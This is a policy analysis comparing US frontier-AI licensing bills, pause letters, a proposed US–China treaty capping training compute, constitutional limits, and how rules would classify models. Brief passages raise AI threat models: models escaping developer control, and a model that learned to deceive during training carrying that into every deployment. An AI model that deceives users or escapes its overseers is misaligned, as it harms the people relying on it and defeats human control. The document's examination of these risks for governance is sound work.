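| Burden of proof | The developer | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | The government, for a halt | The Commerce Department |
| What a violator or dangerous model faces | Prison for up to 20 years, dissolution, forfeiture | A fine of at least $1 million a day | A halt to deployment | A court order halting the model |

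### A model with strong hacking skills and no known victims

Suppose the company from the earlier comparison of laws, which has $2 billion in annual revenue, has trained its model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The model finds unknown flaws in well-protected software. Its safeguards stop most attempts at misuse, nobody has yet used it to harm anyone, and the company wants to release it next month.

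If the Sanders–Casar pause were in force, the company could not lawfully have trained the model. After the pause, it would need a charter, a filed plan and the department's final approval. The sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. But a model uses the same skill to find flaws for a defender as for a thief, and researchers still lack reliable ways to make a model unlearn something. An order to remove the skill could therefore amount to refusing approval.

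Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test the model and report that it is highly capable of hacking, and the company could then release it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could also go ahead if it followed its published framework and its verifiers did their work, unless the government judged the model dangerous enough to halt.

Anthropic's draft would almost certainly allow the release. To stop it, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a judge that a cyberattack of the required size was a near-term risk, even though no one had yet been harmed. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The test concerns future harm, so the lack of such an incident doesn't rule out a halt, but it would make the department's case harder.

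The judge would also have to decide how probable the harm must be. Suppose experts estimate a 2% chance that someone will use the model within a year for an attack costing $20 billion, far above the $1 billion line. A judge who took "near-term risk" to mean that the attack would probably happen would let the release proceed. Another might consider a 2% chance of such a large loss enough to block it. A statute could set the threshold by stating a probability, although experts would then dispute the estimate.

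The expected loss in this example is $400 million. Society would therefore be better off without the model if its benefits, after all its other costs, were $300 million, and better off with it if they were $1 billion. None of the four proposals, as published, would require an official or judge to compare these figures. Their standards concern only danger, so even the permit system falls short of justification as radiation authorities practise it. The department could refuse a model whose benefits exceed the expected loss, and a judge could allow one whose benefits are smaller than the loss.

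ITIF (2026), a think tank for science and technology policy, makes a related objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replied in Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hoped for medical breakthroughs. The bill would allow narrow medical systems trained below the threshold, but it would stop larger general models that might help with research.

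### What the Constitution allows

Opponents would challenge a licensing law in court, and three parts of US constitutional law would probably decide the outcome.

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it settles a question of great economic and political significance. A department that used the 2018 export-control law to require licences for all frontier training would probably fail this test, because that law doesn't mention training runs. A licensing system based on an explicit statute would pass, which is the best legal reason for supporters of permits to seek a new law.

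Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. Courts have applied this rule leniently, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court struck down statutes for breaking it. Wilkins reports that the head of the new AI department would have total authority to define "advanced" AI, with a threshold that can change as the technology does. A hostile court might still object to such broad authority. S. 2938 avoids most of this problem because Congress must approve any new definition the energy secretary proposes.

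In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that required a licence to post encryption software on his website. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also recognised that code performs functions, which the government may regulate if the rule serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to.

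*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* distinguishes three kinds of licence. Under this reasoning, a training licence should be the easiest to defend, because it regulates a very large computation that communicates nothing to anyone. A licence to publish weights comes closest to *Junger*, although people can't read weights as they can read source code. A licence for API access falls somewhere between, because the model's answers are text that users want to receive. The Sanders–Casar bill's charter for developers would therefore be easier to defend than its requirement for approval before deployment.

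Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to speak. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a board that wants to block a film must go to court, prove its case and get a quick decision, and may hold the film back only briefly in the meantime. Anthropic's draft comes close to this procedure, since the Commerce Department has to go to a judge and prove its case. Under a rule requiring approval before deployment, the developer instead has to wait until the department is satisfied.

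Much therefore depends on whether judges see releasing a model as more like showing a film or selling an aircraft. Aircraft makers need a certificate in advance, and few people consider this censorship. The government could more easily argue that it is regulating a product if its rule covered only abilities such as attacking software or designing pathogens, but that argument would fail for a rule against models with certain opinions.

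Due process requires a fair procedure before the government takes someone's liberty or property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. A frontier developer could lose billions, and tests of a new model can easily mislead. Both are reasons to hold a proper hearing, but the danger of waiting is a reason not to.

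In emergencies the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this for mines in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), where inspectors could order dangerous work to stop immediately and the operator could quickly contest the order. Courts could uphold a power to disconnect a model immediately on the same basis if the developer got a prompt hearing.

Criminal penalties also require a law to tell people clearly enough what it forbids. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that an engineer knew a system outperformed people "across most domains". Punishing only reckless violations would make the law fairer, but it wouldn't settle which systems the law forbids.

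### Capture, delay and small developers

The most common objections to permits concern the authority that issues them, which could come to serve the industry it supervises, a problem known as regulatory capture. An AI department would need staff who understand training runs, and most of those people work for developers or may want to later. An established company could also push for rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

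Aviation shows that regulatory capture can badly weaken a permit system. The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft before an airline can fly it, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The permit gave the public confidence in an aircraft that officials had not examined closely enough. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later criticised how much the agency had delegated.

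Lighter rules also give developers influence over their own oversight. Under the state laws, companies write the standards that they must then meet. Anthropic wrote the conditions under which a judge could stop its models, and its draft would allow developers to pay their evaluators. A ban on payment by results helps less than it appears to, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason not to annoy the client. Lenders and investors often have the same complaint about the audits they rely on. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by having the government choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on developers.

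Permits carry a greater risk of capture by politicians. An official who can refuse a charter can keep a company out of the market, and the president would choose the secretary who heads the new department. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, developers have reason to fear that such an official would favour friendly companies. The safeguards that a halt power needs, such as the same tests for rival companies, would also protect developers under a permit system. Congress could also give permit decisions to an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, although recent presidents have contested how independent such bodies may be.

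The other main objection is delay, and it applies particularly to the Sanders–Casar bill, whose pause would last until the new department is fully staffed. The Senate could extend the pause without voting on AI policy by refusing to confirm the secretary, and a president could extend it by hiring slowly. The pause on gain-of-function research was supposed to end within a year but lasted more than three, even though the government needed only a new policy to end it.

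How much delay is worth accepting depends on the risk. Let *b* be the benefit lost for each month a model waits, *t* the length of the review in months, *p* the probability that the model would cause a disaster costing *H*, and *d* the probability that the review would catch the problem. The review is worth the wait when

p × d × H > b × t

Suppose each month's delay costs society $200 million, a disaster would cost $50 billion, and review catches half of all dangerous models. A six-month review loses $1.2 billion in benefits, so it pays off only if the chance of disaster without review exceeds 4.8%. For a one-month review, the threshold is 0.8%. A faster authority can therefore justify reviewing many more models, but an authority that catches no dangerous models can't justify any delay.

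A compromise could follow US drug law, under which a company that wants to test a new medicine on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Applied to training runs, this rule would give developers a predictable starting date. But an understaffed regulator would then approve nearly everything by default, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill it would approve nothing. Which rule people prefer will depend on whether they think a mistaken approval could kill thousands or expect most models to be harmless.

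Applying would cost small developers more relative to their training budgets. If an application costs $5 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run but 10% to the cost of a $50 million run. A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies every year because computing gets cheaper. This affects the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold most, though the department could raise it.

Anthropic's draft instead exempts developers below its revenue and spending thresholds. That spares small companies paperwork, but it could also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. S. 2938 handles cost better because the Energy Department would run the tests itself. A small developer would still have to supply the material, but it wouldn't need to build its own laboratory to test for biological or cyber risks.

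### After the November elections

Democrats won a majority in Congress in the November 2026 elections, and some of them want to act quickly. Wilkins quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence on the first day of the new session. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has joined Sanders and Casar in promoting their bill, now numbered H.R. 10538 in the House. Wilkins writes that moderate Democrats may not support the bill.

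Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. President Trump opposes broad limits on AI and can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A permit system would therefore need many Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors, but it lets developers decide whether to build a model.

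## Proposals to pause frontier AI as public decisions on whether models may exist

Most of the bills in Congress would have a developer, an official or a judge assess one model at a time. People who want to pause frontier AI ask governments, companies or the public to refuse a whole class of models before any developer applies. In radiation protection terms, they want a justification decision of "no, for now". Their proposals differ in who decides, which models the decision covers and what would change it.

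### Six months without anything stronger than GPT-4

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, which asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asks governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not agree quickly.

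The signatories came close to ICRP's idea of justification. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and they did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make that decision. But their terms for ending the pause were narrower. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A developer that followed the protocols could go ahead without anyone weighing the benefits of its model.

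The signatories' standard of proof, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt," was also unclear. In a footnote, they supported it with the OECD's AI principles, which say only that a system must not pose an unreasonable safety risk. A model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster might meet the OECD standard if its benefits were very large, but it would not be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

A laboratory could not easily tell in advance whether a planned model would be more powerful than GPT-4, because that depended on the model's abilities rather than a fixed amount of compute. The signatories also wanted the pause to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they had not explained how to verify it. The laboratories kept training, and no government stopped them.

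Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so experiments on them would have revealed little about later dangers. This is a fair objection to pausing for technical research, but it is weaker against the other half of the letter, which asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources and a system of audits. These institutions take years to build, and the US still had no regulator for frontier training in late 2026.

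### No superintelligence until two conditions are met

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for an open-ended prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be lifted only after scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, and with "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed. According to the Center for AI Safety, they include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right.

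Under the 2023 letter, a developer could hope to resume work after six months, whereas the statement's prohibition stays until both conditions are met. The condition about public support also lets people refuse a system that scientists consider safe, for example because they don't want to lose their jobs to it. This makes the statement closer to justification than the main bills in Congress, whose standards for stopping a model concern only danger. The Future of Life Institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

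But the signatories don't say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public consents. If every prominent expert had to agree, a few sceptics could block the technology for decades. If a majority were enough, scientists employed by developers might make up that majority. A government would also have to decide how to measure public buy-in, such as by a poll or a vote.

The definition of superintelligence is also a problem, because a company could train larger and larger general models while denying that it was trying to build one, and nobody could prove otherwise before a training run. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to close this gap by also pausing work above a compute threshold.

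### Stopping the buildings instead of the models

Sanders had already tried to slow development another way, with a Senate bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the US. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has very high-power server racks or liquid cooling.

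The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, giving workers a share of the economic gains and protecting them from losing their jobs to AI. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, and let affected communities reject them. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. If Congress agreed on strict safety rules but not on how to share the economic gains, the moratorium would continue.

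The bill would not forbid any model. A developer with enough chips already installed could still train a new one, perhaps by taking chips away from customers. The bill might therefore make services slower or more expensive before it reduced the number of risky training runs. The conditions for ending the moratorium require approval only before release, so officials would still have no say over training.

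The bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI training, to any country without comparable laws. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, presents this as a way to promote global coordination on AI safety. Europe would probably lose access to this hardware along with China, because EU law does not require approval before release.

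The Senate sent S. 4214 to its Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, 25 March 2026. Like the other bills, it will lapse in January unless it passes.

### Asking for a brake

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made a more modest request in a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which The Decoder describes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but did not ask for a stop or a pause. In automated AI development, AI systems do much of the research that leads to their successors.

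The employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). Anyone who wanted a pause would still bear the burden of persuading governments to use that option once it existed. The employees set no condition for using it, but they had identified what the 2023 letter lacked, a practical means of slowing everyone at once.

According to the think tank IFP, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with them. A reader who doubts that full automation is close can still accept the last claim, since the option has little downside if it is never used.

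In his September essay, Amodei proposed a plan in which outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting model training. Some agreements between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult.

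In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes powers that would let officials stop a particular training run. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and that authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable. These powers go well beyond Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves any halt to a federal judge. The bill would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

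He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. If each generation takes six months to build with help from the previous one, a 90-day wait that stopped all work would lengthen the cycle to about nine months. Staff could continue with the older model, so the delay would be shorter, but people would still have time to study the new model before it helped to build another.

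Amodei would let authorities block a model above a capability threshold if its safeguards had not kept up. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to a cap on computing power but does not propose specific thresholds.

Anthropic has begun to act on these ideas. It moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI announced its pauses after Astra existed, whereas Anthropic acted before the main training run. Anthropic also acted alone, although its prospectus had indicated that it would not slow frontier development by itself. Amodei will extend the delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. The company still intends to build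 the model, so it has decided when and how to train it rather than whether it should exist.

### A treaty that forbids the largest runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI could escape human control, has drafted an agreement to halt frontier AI development worldwide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the US and China that would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing AI models.

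The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Two models that anyone can download already exceed it, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The treaty would therefore forbid companies to repeat training runs whose results are already public. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

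The treaty's proponents also want to ban some AI research. According to an estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a training run at the treaty's limit could match one that takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, and after four years, one that takes about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A fixed limit would gradually stop working unless the coalition lowered it or slowed the research. But a research ban would prevent some useful discoveries, and inspectors would have to decide which ideas are dangerous before anyone has tested them.

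The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it after researchers have solved alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods will work on superintelligence, and the world has strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. The US and China would be the first members of the council in charge, so two governments would decide for everyone else whether development was justified.

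| Proposal | Who decides | What it stops | What ends the halt | Who has to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Laboratories, or governments if laboratories don't act | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, with shared safety protocols | Developers, that their systems are safe |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nobody named | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Whoever wants to build it |
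| U.S. Senate, S. 4214 | Congress | Building and upgrading AI data centres | New laws, including approval before release | Whoever wants the data centres, and later developers before release |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing | Does not apply | Whoever wants to slow down |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Developers, unless an authority steps in | Unsafe models, and for 60 to 90 days the use of a new model to improve its successors | Adequate safeguards, or the end of the wait | The authority, except during the waiting period |
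| Scher and colleagues | A council led by the US and China | Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and some research | Proven alignment methods and global controls | Whoever wants to build |

The 2025 statement and the treaty reverse the burden of proof most fully, since the halt would stay in place if evidence were lacking. Amodei's rule for models that pass a capability threshold would partly reverse it if a statute required developers to demonstrate their safeguards. If officials instead had to show that the safeguards were inadequate, the rule would be an ordinary power to order a halt.

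### Who opposes a halt, and on what terms

President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

The heads of several American companies supported pacing but meant different things by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the risks of internal deployment.

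Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause some training, partly in response to the July letter, while reportedly working on more powerful models. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Some critics think Amodei's plan gives officials too much power. Freedom Bunker cites Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei does not explain how to control the regulator. Le Pogam also argues that established companies would write rules that keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the second complaint, but a company would lose the exemption when it reached the frontier, just as it became a serious competitor.

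Others find the plan too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Casar responds that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

The findings in S. 4214 suggest that some developers object mainly to stopping alone. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. They also quote Amodei as being "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

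In November, Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. If everyone stopped, only the concern about authoritarian states would disappear. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks him to state whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei also promises to stop if he concludes that building AI safely is impossible, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find that out.

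### If one country refuses, another may build

Many opponents of a pause, and some supporters, argue that if one country refuses to allow a model, a developer in another country will build it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem between laboratories, each of which risks falling behind if it stops alone. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

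Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Even if both countries paused, Scher and colleagues expect another country to catch up within a couple of years unless the pause were global.

But the objection also assumes that an American model would make people safer. Compare each outcome with a world in which neither country builds the model. Let *a* be the expected loss if both build it and *c* the loss if only the other country does. Let *q* be the probability that an American refusal persuades the other country to stop. Refusing is better when

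(1 − q) × c < a

Suppose *a* is $100 billion and *c*, the figure if only the other country builds, is $150 billion because there would be no American model to help defend against the foreign one. The US should then refuse to build only if the chance that the other country follows is more than one in three. If an American model provided no defence and only added a second source of danger, *c* would be lower than *a*, and the US should refuse even if the other country were certain not to follow.

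Amodei believes that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a model that finds software flaws can help a defender fix them first. The argument is less persuasive for a model that might escape its developer's control, because every country that builds one adds another chance of escape.

A short halt can also make sense when nobody else follows. A country with a nine-month lead that stops for three months still has a six-month lead, and its researchers gain three months to work on safety. This reasoning supports delays like Anthropic's but not an indefinite halt by one country, which would eventually use up any lead.

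### Counting chips

Supporters of an international halt reply that large training runs are hard to hide, because the chips they need come from a concentrated supply chain. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would find existing chips, track new ones and check how owners use them. Anyone whose chips had more total computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

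If an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 16 of them running continuously would take about a week to reach the threshold above which a training run needs approval, and about two years to reach the treaty's absolute limit. Small unmonitored groups could therefore evade the approval rule quite easily, but would struggle to build a forbidden model unless algorithms improved a great deal.

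The United Nations (2025) describes other ways to check compliance, including audit records that are hard to falsify, hardware that can provide evidence of what developers have done, and legal protection for whistleblowers. It warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside verification. Scher and colleagues think the technology for remotely checking chips is immature, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Governments would be reluctant to grant this access if the same data centres did military work.

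Amodei's waiting period would be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but they could not tell from either whether engineers had used a new model to write code for its successor. Evaluators working inside the company might notice, and the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". But according to thezvi, the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Foreign companies would also have to admit evaluators that their rivals trusted.

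After detecting a violation, governments would still have to stop it. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those fail, disrupting the project by other means. Such threats could restrain a small state, but they might start a dangerous conflict if the US or China broke the agreement.

### How far the US and China have got

The treaty also needs two governments that compete in AI to agree. The Toda Peace Institute argues that Amodei's coalition of democracies would lack verification and legitimacy because it excludes much of the world, although a biological weapon designed with a frontier model would threaten people everywhere. The US–Chinese council would cover more of the industry, but other countries would at first have little say in a decision that binds them.

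Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomes these steps in his second essay. IFP recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures.

Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and only later restrict training, so a hotline could be an early step towards their treaty. However, a hotline only lets one government warn the other that something has gone wrong. To enforce a limit on training, each government would need to know where the other's chips are and what they are used for, and the September steps do not provide for that.

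## One decision for a class of models or one for each model

A treaty that forbids all training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a single decision about every model that would need more compute, including models nobody has designed yet. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, officials would also decide on each advanced model separately before release. Radiation authorities mostly decide by class. For example, once the UK's Justifying Authority has approved a class of practice, it reconsiders it only if important new evidence appears.

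Class decisions work for radiation because the members of a class resemble each other. Every reactor in the class that Defra approved in 2026 will have the same basic design, so a judgement about one holds for the rest. Frontier models are less alike, even when developers train them with equal compute, so class decisions about AI need a definition that groups similar models together.

### Where to draw the line

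In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should approach frontier AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), suggests judging a boundary between classes of models by how early anyone can tell which side a model falls on, how easily they can measure this, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

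Developers can estimate training compute before training, the methods for counting it are fairly settled, and data centre operators can check it. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Models of this type also perform better when they spend more computation on each question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

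Even counting a model's training compute raises legal questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, and whether work should count twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. If a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, lawmakers must also decide whether the law covers a smaller successor built on that design. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in California but not in New York. Developers could also plan their training runs to end just below the threshold.

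A capability threshold groups models by what makes them dangerous, but it can be applied only once there is something to test. It also gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, because a company that doesn't test won't learn that its model belongs to the regulated class. Bommasani and colleagues warn, from experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, that a rule can have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

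Classifying models by intended use comes closest to radiation law. Lawmakers would have to define the uses, and a loose definition can reach far, as in HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to things like jobs and loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. A tighter definition could solve that problem, but not their other objection, that a model which learned to deceive people during training keeps that tendency in every use, and a hospital or bank that buys the model can hardly detect it.

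Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead define a class of companies. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare developers with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A medicine already on sale, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. A hosted model is like the bank's product because the developer keeps changing it and has to keep guarding it.

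Supervising the company also covers dangers that no single model poses. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has both a very capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Each might pass a review alone, but the two together could be dangerous.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one company, and with so few frontier developers the split would be easy to spot. Small developers are a more serious problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model. They also warn that general measures of company size would cover large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only spending on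 general-purpose AI would mostly exclude those firms, but it would still miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

An entity rule also determines only which companies are supervised. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether supervision means publishing reports or something as strict as nuclear licensing. Even a licence would only establish that a company is fit to build models, and somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model should be built.

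### One family of models under seven rules

Suppose a company trains a base model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and post-trains it into a general assistant, a programming version and a medical version. A smaller company then uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a distilled copy on the programming version's answers. Finally, the first company, without training its assistant further, gives it new tools that let several copies work together, run code and check each other's results.

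The authority is worried about models that can break into well-protected systems without human help. The programming version and the distilled copy can do this, and so can the assistant with the new tools. The base model, the assistant without tools and the medical version can't.

| Rule | Decisions for the authority | Dangerous changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One decision on all training above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1 | The distilled copy and the tools; the programming version gets no separate look |
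| Permit for each model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with every version counting as a new model | 4 | The distilled copy and the tools |
| The same permit, with only base models counting as new | 1 | All three |
| Capability threshold, with a test after every change | 3, after 6 tests | None, if the tests work and everyone runs them |
| Approval of each intended use | 3 | All three, because the intended uses stay the same |
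| Licence for developers that spend over $1 billion a year | 1, then regular reviews | The distilled copy |
| Ban on superintelligence | None in advance, but up to 6 findings on whether a system qualifies | All three, because skill at hacking alone is not superintelligence |

A lower compute threshold would not easily solve the problem of the distilled copy. The copy's training used half the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If producing the answers it learned from took another 10<sup>24</sup>, the total would be 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still below the threshold. A rule could count the original model's compute toward the copy's total. But many developers train on internet text, some of it written by chatbots, so lawmakers would have to decide how much text from another model makes a new model a copy.

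The capability rule does best in the table, but only if someone runs all six tests. The small company may not know how to test for hacking skills, and the large one may not think of a set of tools as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the second problem by requiring the developer to report regularly on new abilities in any of its systems and to disclose, between reports, any major step likely to bring a substantial gain in ability, whatever the developer calls it. This works for notification, but under a permit system somebody would still have to define which steps must wait for consent.

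That definition largely determines how much work the authority has. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten. If there are five, and each produces two base models a year with three versions of each, the authority has 40 decisions to make a year. If each review takes four people six weeks, it needs about 21 reviewers, each working 46 weeks a year. If each developer also updates its three current versions every month, and every update counts as a new model, there are another 180 decisions and the authority needs about 115 reviewers. An authority with 21 would have to review less thoroughly or stop treating small updates as new models, and either choice could let through an update that adds a dangerous skill.

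### Who would test for superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence applies to every developer, so it avoids the work of deciding on each model. But it needs a definition that a court can apply, and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed theirs within three weeks.

The first version, which Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so. Existing models arguably qualified already, since they write, translate, program and answer exam questions at least as well as most adults. The new federal agency was to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which might have included products that millions of people use.

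The bill introduced on 23 September instead covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", in the sponsors' wording as reprinted by Orlando Advocate. This makes it harder to argue that today's models qualify. But neither the bill's summary nor its announcement specifies a test, a pass mark or which people officials should compare a system with.

Suppose officials test a model in 20 domains. It beats the average adult in 16, the average professional in nine and the best living expert in three. It exceeds human performance in most domains if "human" means an average adult, but not if it means a professional or the best expert. Suppose the officials choose the professional, then split mathematics, one of the nine domains where the model beat the professional, into four fields. If it does so in all four, its score becomes 12 out of 23, and the same model now counts as superintelligent.

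The new department, advised by a board of scientists, could settle such details in its rules. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range of abilities becomes unacceptable. Ability grows gradually, so any line they chose would separate two very similar models.

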